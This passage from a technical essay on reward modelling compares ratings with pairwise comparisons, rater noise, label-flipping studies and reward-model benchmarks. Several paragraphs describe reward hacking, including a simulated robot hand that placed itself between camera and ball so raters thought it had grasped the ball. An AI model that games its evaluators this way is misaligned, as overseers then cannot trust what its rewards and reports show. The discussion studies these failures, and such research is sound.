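| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
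| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no true answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. The 2014 paper had reported a 46% error for distance scores, so the advantage of comparisons on that task is much smaller than it first appeared.

Comparisons were more accurate than scores on six of the seven tasks, and on all seven, comparing took workers less time (44% to 73% as long as scoring the same items). People evidently don't compare two items by scoring each one first. Because each comparison covers two items, the times suggest that one comparison takes roughly as long as one score. However, the clearest gains came from perceptual tasks such as circles and notes. Judging taglines is probably closer to judging a chatbot's prose, and on that task the difference was small and favoured scores.

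A method with less error per answer may not give better final estimates, because each comparison yields only a yes or no. Shah and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the error of both methods for normally distributed noise. With $n$ labels spread evenly over $d$ items, the worst-case squared error per item is $\sigma_c^2 d/n$ for scores, where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in a score. For comparisons, it is $d/n$ times the squared noise in a comparison, times a factor that depends on how widely the items differ relative to that noise. Once there are enough labels, the better method therefore depends on the noise and the spread of quality, not on the number of items or labels.

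The theorem's bounds are too loose to locate the break-even point usefully. Even when the items barely differ, the upper bound for comparisons is 400,000 times the lower bound. It is more useful to follow Shah and colleagues' practical advice, which is to collect a few labels of both kinds on items with known answers and measure the noise.

They also pooled the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time. Comparisons gave a much lower squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330), a somewhat lower one for notes (0.444 against 0.508) and about the same for spelling (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons also gave better rankings on all three tasks. For distances, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.547 from comparisons and only 0.085 from scores. The figure for scores is surprisingly low if individual workers' scores put 80% of pairs in the right order. One possible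 reason is that a single wild guess can badly distort an average of five scores, while a comparison limits how far off any one answer can be.

### Raters with private scales

Some raters are generous and others strict. Suppose a generous rater adds 2 to every score and a strict one adds nothing. If response A is worth 3 and response B is worth 2, the generous rater gives them 5 and 4, and the strict one gives them 3 and 2. The gap is 1 in both cases because each rater's offset cancels when we subtract the scores. But if the strict rater scores A and the generous one scores B, A gets 3 and B gets 4, so the worse response seems better.

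Let $t$ be the standard deviation of these offsets across raters. Two scores carry $1/(2(s^2+t^2))$ units of information about the gap if they come from different people, and $1/(2s^2)$ if they come from the same person, because that person's offset cancels. With $s=1$ and $t=1.5$, these values are 0.15 for different people and 0.50 for the same person. A comparison of equal responses carries 0.25, so in this example two scores are more informative than a comparison only if the same person gives both. Fitting individual ratings by squared error doesn't cancel the offsets automatically. The developer has to fit the differences within each rater's scores, or estimate each rater's offset and subtract it.

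Subtraction also doesn't correct for differences in how widely raters spread their scores. One rater's step from 2 to 3 might equal another's step from 1 to 9. More elaborate corrections can make the scores less useful. John Langford, a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, found that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". Many researchers concluded that only the ranking within each person's scores can be trusted.

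Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove otherwise. They imagine two reviewers who each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Each reviewer can use any scale that gives better papers higher scores. Neither reviewer has seen both papers, so a method that uses only rankings has to toss a coin. Choosing the higher-scored paper is no better if one reviewer always gives higher scores than the other. No deterministic rule beats the coin toss for every pair of scales.

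A rule with some randomness does. It picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that starts at 50% and rises with the difference $g$ between the scores, such as

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

Suppose the papers are worth 0.8 and 0.3, and the second reviewer adds 1 to every score. If the first reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3. The worse paper is ahead by 0.5, and the rule is right 33% of the time. If the second reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. The better paper is ahead by 1.5, and the rule is right 80% of the time. The average over the two assignments is 57%. This average is always above 50% because each reviewer would score the better paper higher than the worse one. If one assignment puts the worse paper ahead, the other must therefore put the better paper ahead by a larger margin, and the rule favors the higher score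 more strongly when the margin is larger.

Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many items in which each reviewer scores a pair, provided that every true ranking is equally likely beforehand. Scores therefore contain usable information beyond their order even when nothing is known about the scales. But the amount can be tiny. In a simulation with one reviewer who adds 1, the rule reduced the error rate from 50% to about 45.5% at best. With two accurate reviewers, the rule was wrong 37.5% of the time, while trusting the higher score would always have been right. Wang and Shah also limit their claim to careful work such as peer review and note that quick crowdsourced scores may not even agree with the same person's rankings.

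Raters' private standards are a much bigger problem when the scale is coarse. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies people who agree on the order of the items and give a thumbs-up to everything above a personal threshold. Such ratings separate two items only if somebody's threshold falls between them. If the thresholds are unknown, a nearly perfect ranking of $n$ items takes on the order of $n^2$ people, compared with about $n\log n$ well-chosen comparisons. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 people versus several hundred comparisons.

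### Finer grades and ties

A comparison can also record more than a winner. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out that Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then merged the top two and discarded the rest. They propose keeping every grade as a number $z$ between 0 and 1, with a tie at 0.5, and minimising

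$$-z\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-z)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss when $z$ is 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues assume only that the average grade for a pair equals the share of people who prefer A. If 80% do, yes-or-no labels have a variance of 0.16. If ties are allowed, raters could choose "A is better" 60% of the time and "tie" 40%, which gives the same average but a variance of only 0.06. If the scale included 0.8 and every rater chose it, the variance would be zero. They prove that finer grades of this kind never increase, and may reduce, a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

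They tested this on small Llama and Gemma models with a public set of 80,000 comparisons, using a larger reward model to generate the labels. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs on held-out pairs from the same data and on RewardBench, a separate test collection.

| Labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
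| 3 levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| 5 levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The differences on held-out pairs were no larger than the variation between runs. On RewardBench, finer labels raised scores by 3 to 4 percentage points, and most of the gain came from adding a tie label.

A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of labels fixed. Making 25% to 75% of the labels ties raised held-out accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points, but results on RewardBench were mixed. Training on ties alone failed, since a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

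These labels met the assumption by construction, but human grades may not, because a rater may grade how much better a response is rather than how many people would prefer it. If one response only fixes a spelling mistake in the other, a rater would naturally call it "slightly better", which might be converted to a label of 0.75, even though nearly everyone would prefer it. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, but they didn't test whether raters can judge this.

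Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, reach the opposite conclusion about grades. They prove that, with enough data, counting wins ranks items more accurately than adding up graded preferences. In their model, however, the true gap between two items affects only which one wins. Once the winner is known, the strength of the stated preference is noise, so including it can only make the ranking less accurate. Their test on film ratings is more persuasive, because counting wins also predicted held-out preferences better. But the test scored only predictions of which film was preferred, not by how much, which suits a method that counts wins.

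Developers can train one model on both comparisons and ratings. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) does this by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of average appeal, whose position the model learns. In simulations with randomly chosen pairs and equal costs, mixing the two formats did not help. It helped when accuracy mattered most for the best items, comparisons cost eight times as much as ratings, and the system first used the cheaper ratings to find promising items to compare. In the most favourable case, a weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9, and spending 10% of the budget on the second format achieved nearly all of that gain.

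## How noisy human ratings are

Scores can be more or less informative to a developer than comparisons, depending on how noisy each is. In published studies, agreement among people judging chatbot responses ranges from near-perfect to little better than chance. The range is partly due to real differences between tasks, and partly to how researchers measure agreement and which labels they discard before measuring it.

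### Agreement between raters

The 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors sounds high, but two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each rater kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If each response in a pair is equally likely to win, $p_e$ is 0.5 and the contractors' kappa is 0.46.

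Kappa can be low despite near-total agreement when one label is rare. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use a person's stated preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because, with one person accepting everything, they would be expected to agree that often by chance.

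In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so nobody could declare a tie. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, and got 0.489 on the raw labels.

The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs whose three labels still differed by more than two points. Kappa rose to 0.843. Removing the 22% of pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

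The two later figures are almost useless as measures of how well people agree. If three raters chose among the six options at random, their true kappa would be 0, but the rule about spread would keep 28% of the pairs, and kappa on those pairs would be 0.83. Removing the pairs that average to zero would raise it to 0.86. With five raters, the rule never removes any pairs, because at least three of the answers must be on the same side of zero, and answers on the same side are at most two points apart.

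The real raters were clearly not guessing, since their raw kappa of 0.489 was well above 0. Filtering may also produce better training data. But the raw kappa is the figure that measures how much people agree about chatbot responses, and a deployed chatbot will also receive the kind of prompt that the filter removed.

Agreement figures for Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data, part of a collection called HH-RLHF, are less direct. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects error rates from earlier work. AI judges contradicted the recorded human choice on roughly 28% to 30% of the Anthropic pairs. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, 19% to 37% of crowd workers' choices counted as noise. Wang and colleagues also report that large reward models trained on HH-RLHF scored no more than 60% on a set of hard chat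 comparisons where guessing would score 50%, while a model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. They attribute the gap to noisy labels, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

At the other extreme, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.967 between the scores of nine people who rated chatbot responses. Agreement that high doesn't guarantee that the ratings are right. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe researchers at UCLA whose rules for classifying violence on television were so strict that their raters agreed closely, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime show.

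### The same rater, asked twice

Two people may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. Asking the same person again helps distinguish these cases.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT questions, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Raters could also answer "about the same", so some of the apparent reversals may have been changes from a preference to a tie.

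A rater who repeats only 68% of their choices may still usually pick the response they really favour. If they pick it with probability $p$ each time, they repeat themselves with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 68% when $p$ is 0.8. By the same reasoning, contractors who agree 73% of the time might each be picking the better response 84% of the time, as long as their errors are independent.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two public datasets for people who had scored nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 cases. One person scored the same stock reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, scores for two wordings of the same request differed by more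 than 30 points in 17% of pairs. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

They then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given identical text very different scores. They attributed 57% to raters having no opinion and 32% to raters forming one on the spot, depending on what came to mind. All 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, so we can't infer from these shares how many labels in a typical dataset lack an opinion behind them.

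On some tasks, each rater is consistent but different raters use different standards. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged how similar two responses were, rather than which was better. Their agreement with one another, measured by a relative of kappa called Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Carelessness can't explain most of this disagreement, because raters gave stable answers when they saw a pair again later with the order reversed.

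The share of rater noise that is aleatoric therefore depends on the task and on the information in the reward model's inputs. A stable difference in taste between two raters appears random if the inputs don't identify the rater, but a model given that information could learn to predict it.

### Slips, tastes and shared biases

Collecting more labels is a good way to correct accidental mistakes. In Kraus and Kroll's example, if people disagree about how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, someone has miscounted, and a majority vote will probably correct the error.

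When raters disagree about whether a remark is sexist, they are drawing on their own beliefs and experience, so a majority vote discards information about what people want. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that collecting opinions from a diverse group doesn't help much if training then picks one acceptable answer and treats the others as wrong. Some apparent differences in values are differences in how people read the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both raters would pass a consistency test, so a developer would have to find the problem by asking them what they meant, and fix it by rewriting the instructions.

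Raters can also share biases other than a preference for length. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* describes reward models that give too much weight to length and to agreeing with the user, and too little to factual accuracy. It attributes much of this to raters who lack the knowledge or time to judge well. The order of the responses may also matter. Wang and colleagues' raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though a stronger model may have written the second response more often.

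Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time and errors are independent. The chance that at least three out of five are right is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2+5(0.7)^4(0.3)+(0.7)^5=0.84$$

If instead all five raters always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single rater. In a less extreme case, each rater is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs but only 10% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the worse response in those pairs is longer and sounds more confident. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall.

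| Majority accuracy | 1 rater | 5 raters | 25 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors on every pair | 70% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| Shared bias on a quarter of pairs | 70% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Two raters with independent errors would agree on 58% of pairs, while the two with the shared bias would agree on 82%. A developer who chose the raters with higher agreement would pick the biased ones. For the same reason, stable averages are weak evidence of quality. The pooled preferences in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, were almost the same in random halves of the data, with a reliability of about 0.97. This shows that the result is reproducible, as *LLMAdBench* acknowledges, but a bias that everyone shared would be just as reproducible.

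### How much random noise training tolerates

Researchers can measure the effect of labeling errors by adding some deliberately. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs in four public datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the data. They conclude that performance was unaffected until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels.

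In the paper's experiments, models trained with 30% of the labels flipped kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data. If its best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of that would leave 55%, which is close to guessing. The flips also came on top of any errors already in the data. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 30% at random would raise that to 40%.

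Still, it is striking that accuracy held up as well as it did. Flipping a share $\eta$ of the labels changes a response's chance of winning from $p$ to

$$p'=\eta+(1-2\eta)p$$

With 30% of labels flipped, a response that used to win 90% of comparisons wins 66%. It is still the favourite, and accuracy only measures whether the model picks the favourite. In Shen and colleagues' models, the predicted probabilities likewise moved towards 50% as the noise increased.

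Noisy ratings distort the sizes of the rewards more than their order. Under the Bradley-Terry model, flipping 30% of the ratings shrinks a reward gap of 4.6 to 0.83 and a gap of 0.41 to 0.16, so the larger gap goes from 11 times the smaller one to about five times. Since the policy responds to the size of a reward gap, a reward model can keep its accuracy and still give the policy a distorted target.

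Random flips also make each label less informative. When two responses are equally good, flipping labels with probability $\eta$ multiplies the Fisher information in each label by $(1-2\eta)^2$. A developer would need about 6 times as many labels to make up for 30% flips, 25 times as many for 40%, and 100 times as many for 45%. A large dataset can still contain enough information after a sixfold loss, particularly if it was larger than necessary. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples were often enough for good results on RewardBench.

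Gao and colleagues measured the trained policy instead. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. Simulated raters with error rates from 5% to 50% then compared responses from a 770-million-parameter model. They trained that model on these comparisons using Rafailov and colleagues' method, and counted how often its responses after training beat those from before.

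When noise was below 30%, adding another 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, which fits the steep rise in the number of labels needed. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. Increasing the drift penalty generally didn't help, but removing low-confidence pairs helped with some kinds of noise.

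Gao and colleagues also report that three kinds of noise did about equal damage. In one, raters flipped labels at a fixed rate; in another, they erred more often on close pairs; in the third, each response's score had a random error. But all three were random, so no simulated rater consistently favoured long or flattering answers. If the people who supplied the original comparisons did, the 11-billion-parameter model would have learned that preference, and it would have become part of the experiment's ground truth.

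### Reward models that estimate the noise

An ordinary reward model gives similar scores to a response that everyone finds mediocre and one that half of people love and half hate. Some newer models output both a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response.

With ratings, this is fairly straightforward. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained such a model, URM, on the HelpSteer2 ratings. One version minimises, for each rating $y$,

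$$\log s+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2}$$

A larger $s$ reduces the penalty for a prediction error but increases the first term, so the best $s$ matches the actual spread of the ratings. For ratings of 2, 3 and 4, the best $s$ is 0.82.

A second version draws a random reward from the predicted distribution and minimises its squared distance from the rating. That squared distance averages $(\mu-y)^2+s^2$, which falls as $s$ falls. Training therefore pushes $s$ towards zero however much the raters disagree, as Lou and colleagues acknowledge, so $s$ no longer measures disagreement. This version still scored higher on RewardBench, at 92.9 against 91.7 from one starting model and 89.9 against 87.6 from another.

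Even the first version doesn't cleanly separate uncertainty due to differences in taste from uncertainty due to the model's ignorance. Lou and colleagues tested it on multiplication problems with large numbers, which they chose because the model wouldn't know how to judge them, and its predicted spread rose. Multiplication has one right answer, so the extra spread reflects the model's ignorance.

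Comparisons make the problem harder. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fit a mean and a spread for each response's reward, using only comparisons. Their model, PURM, averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible rewards of both responses, so a wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a penalty from the reward of any response whose reward distribution overlaps heavily with those of other responses. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 training steps, compared with 1,500 for an ordinary reward model. They tested for hacking with another reward model, trained on the other half of the same data, so the test couldn't detect hacking that exploited a bias common to both halves.

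Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why comparisons alone are a weak basis for estimating spread. If rewards are normally distributed, the chance that A beats B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Means of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1 give A a 76% chance of winning. So do means of 2 and 0 with spreads of 2. Doubling everything never changes a single prediction, so no number of comparisons can settle the scale. In practice the trouble goes further, because most datasets have only two responses per prompt. That gives one win rate from which to work out two means and two spreads.

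Fang and colleagues solve this by asking two extra questions about individual responses, such as whether each is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose the thresholds for these two judgments are rewards of 0 and 1. If a response clears the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time, its reward has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If it clears them 69% and 50% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. Fang and colleagues prove that the two probabilities determine the mean and spread for every response.

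In the experiments, the anchor labels came from existing reward models and AI judges instead of people. On one dataset of about 8,000 comparisons, anchors from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model to 80.4%, but accuracy on a second benchmark fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Policies trained with the anchored models also degraded less during reinforcement learning. The proof is sound, but the experiments don't show that better estimates of human disagreement caused the gains, because the anchored models also had a capable judge's label for each response and the baselines didn't.

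These spreads are meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers usually train several reward models and see where they differ. *RewardUQ* compares two methods of this kind with two others and finds that none is consistently best. Starting from a network already trained as a reward model often mattered more than the choice of method. The paper didn't test whether any of the estimates improve reinforcement learning.

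### Random noise or predictable error

The flipping experiments support the view that noisy labels are manageable, as do image classifiers that learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with 20 random labels for every correct one. Much of the work on noisy preferences makes similarly optimistic assumptions. For example, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) assumes a single error rate below one half, which means the better response always wins in the long run.

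Their critics reply that human errors are regular enough to predict. A reward model can fit its labels by learning what makes a response good or by learning what makes raters approve of it. The two differ only where raters are wrong, and there the second fits the labels better. Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that PURM became less certain as they reversed more of the training pairs, until half were reversed. Beyond that point, when errors outnumbered correct labels, it grew more confident again, but in the wrong answers. A bias that makes most raters choose wrongly on one kind of prompt should likewise make a reward model confident in the wrong answers to those prompts, even if only a small share of all labels is wrong.

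Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it moves the policy towards whatever scores well. In an early experiment with human comparisons, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so it looked to raters as if it had grasped the ball. Defenders of RLHF answer that a language model starts with mostly sensible behaviour and that the drift penalty limits how far it can move towards such tricks. The disagreement is therefore partly about how strongly developers will optimise the policy, and a penalty that was strong enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one.

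Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even inconsistent ratings can be skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be because raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also say it is unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

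On present evidence, the critics are right that shared bias is harder to fix than random noise. Random noise makes estimates less certain and shrinks the estimated differences between rewards. Collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty, though it is expensive, and a developer who knows the flip rate can correct for the shrinkage. Neither step removes a bias that raters share, nor does asking the same people for ratings instead of comparisons. It is much less clear how large the shared biases are in current datasets, since the label-flipping experiments didn't include any.

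One response is to model the raters' reliability. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how likely a rater's choice is to match what they would want if they could judge properly. In a test with unreliable raters, the resulting models put more weight on factual accuracy. But developers have to know where raters go wrong to make this adjustment. They can't learn this from comparisons alone, because an error that all raters make produces the same data as a shared preference would.

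## Regression against Bradley-Terry on the same human judgments

Asking raters a different question might help a reward model learn more from what they know, but it won't remove a bias they all share. To test whether it helps, researchers keep the prompts and responses fixed and change only the form of the labels or the loss. Apart from a few simulations, the labels are opinions from people or AI judges, so the results are about how to record and fit opinions. None of the experiments compares opinions with measured outcomes.

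### An early test on translations

One of the first tests was in machine translation. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) took 400 pairs of English translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and another 14 compared them in pairs.

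Agreement was poor in both groups, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Rescaling each person's ratings to the same average and spread raised alpha for ratings to 0.28. When the same pair came up again, people who compared translations were more consistent than people who rated them (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few raters the difference could be due to chance.

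The team then fitted one reward model to the rescaled ratings by squared error and another to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. On new translations, the regression model's scores correlated at 0.22 with a standard measure of translation quality, against 0.13 for the Bradley-Terry model. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 27.0 to 28.1 with the regression model and to 27.8 with the Bradley-Terry model. The 0.3-point gap is small compared with the roughly 7 points that training on human translations of the talks would have added, but it exceeded the variation between runs.

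Human error doesn't explain regression's advantage. In a simulation, the team replaced the ratings with automatic quality scores and gave the Bradley-Terry model the exact win probability implied by each difference in score. These labels had no errors and reflected the size of every difference, but regression still led by about the same margin.

A more likely reason is that a Bradley-Terry model adds an arbitrary offset to the rewards for each prompt, here each German sentence. The correlation covers translations of many different sentences, so differences between the offsets lower it even if the model ranks the translations of each sentence well. These differences also add noise to reinforcement learning, because Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted a running average of all rewards, which doesn't remove them. Some later methods sample several responses to a prompt and subtract from each response's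 reward the average reward of the others, which cancels the offset exactly. Regression's advantage might therefore be smaller today.

The experiment also used very few labels. To keep the networks from memorising them, the team drew 80% of the training batches from about 90,000 other translations that it had scored automatically. Hardly anyone followed up the experiment at the time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticised researchers for promoting pairwise preferences for summarization and language modelling without evaluating how reliable they were.

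### The same responses, rated and compared

HelpSteer2-Preference allowed a larger test because its raters had both scored and compared the same responses. The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. However, raters often preferred one of two equally rated responses.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The plain version ignores the strength of a preference. The other two turn it into a number $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If $\Delta$ is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, the margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, is

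$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

and the scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is

$$L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss requires a wider gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the network a "much better" pair three times. The table gives the strength of the push towards a wider gap for a pair that raters graded "much better", for which $m$ is 3.

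| Current gap $\Delta$ | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right order) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 (right order) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 (wrong order) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 (wrong order) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The margin loss keeps widening the reward gap on pairs that the network already ranks correctly, and its gradient with respect to that gap never exceeds 1 in size. The scaled loss has its largest gradients on strong preferences that the network gets wrong. Training therefore takes into account which mistakes matter most, which Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows is missing from judgments that record only which response is better.

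Wang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs that a model ranks correctly, averaged over four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training method | Starting from Llama | Starting from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
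| Regression, all five qualities | 92.4 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression beat plain Bradley-Terry by 1.5 points on RewardBench, but its lead fell to 0.3 when Bradley-Terry also used the strength of preferences. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so random sampling alone gives each score a standard error of roughly half a point, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The team also tried several learning rates and checkpoints for each model and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

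The two methods weren't perfectly matched either. The regression models trained twice on ratings of about 20,000 responses, while the Bradley-Terry models trained once on the 6,766 pairs left after the team removed those with inconsistent or nearly balanced verdicts. Even so, I think Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the choice between the two methods matters little if the loss uses all the information in the labels.

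The second column shows that the two kinds of label work better together. The gain seems to come from the extra labels, not the second round of training. When Wang and colleagues repeated the second round with comparisons derived from the old ratings, the model scored 92.9, slightly lower than the regression model they started from. With direct comparisons of the same responses, it scored 93.7. Reversing the order didn't help. A regression model that started from the scaled Bradley-Terry model scored only 92.2. They attribute this to the mismatch in scale, since Bradley-Terry rewards ran from about −35 to 5 and the ratings only from 0 to 4.

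They got their best score, 94.1, by extrapolating the change in the network's weights between the regression model and the final model by a factor of 1.52. They tried nearly 30 factors, so the gain of 0.4 points could be a result of picking the best of many attempts.

### From reward models to policies

A better RewardBench score is useful only if it leads to a better policy. Wang and colleagues checked part of this by training policies with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward of a response and trains the policy directly with the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues evaluated the policies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which an AI judge compares each response with one from an early version of GPT-4.

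The three losses made no visible difference on Arena-Hard. Policies trained with the plain, margin and scaled versions won 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% of the time, with margins of error of about 3 points. The labels mattered more, since DPO on comparisons derived from the ratings won only 47.7%. It also did worse on AlpacaEval, another test with an AI judge (32.6% against 40.4%). So for training on comparisons, collecting them directly is better than deriving them from ratings. But all four policies did worse on Arena-Hard than the model they started from, which won 55.7%.

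Reinforcement learning with the reward model that scored 94.1 did much better and reached 85.0% on Arena-Hard. The team didn't repeat that run with the regression model that scored 93.0, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of reward model trains the better policy.

### What newer benchmarks show

The 94.1 model led a field of more than 140 on RewardBench on 1 October 2024. High scores there have turned out to be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives, beside its overall average, a second one that leaves RewardBench out because of known contamination, meaning that test material had found its way into training data. It also reports results on two newer benchmarks, PPE and RMB:

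| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (regression) | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (Bradley-Terry) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |

The Skywork model came within 0.3 points of Wang and colleagues' best score on RewardBench, but it was not far above chance on PPE's human preferences. The regression model scored higher than the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench and RMB but lower on both parts of PPE. These models differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function. But it shows that which model scores higher can depend on the benchmark, even when the gaps are far larger than the 1.5 points between regression and plain Bradley-Terry.

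The results depend partly on who decides which answer is right. Wang and colleagues found that their best model nearly matched the Skywork model on the hard chat pairs that people judged, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points on those that GPT-4 judged. They suspect that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data.

### Putting a price on an improvement

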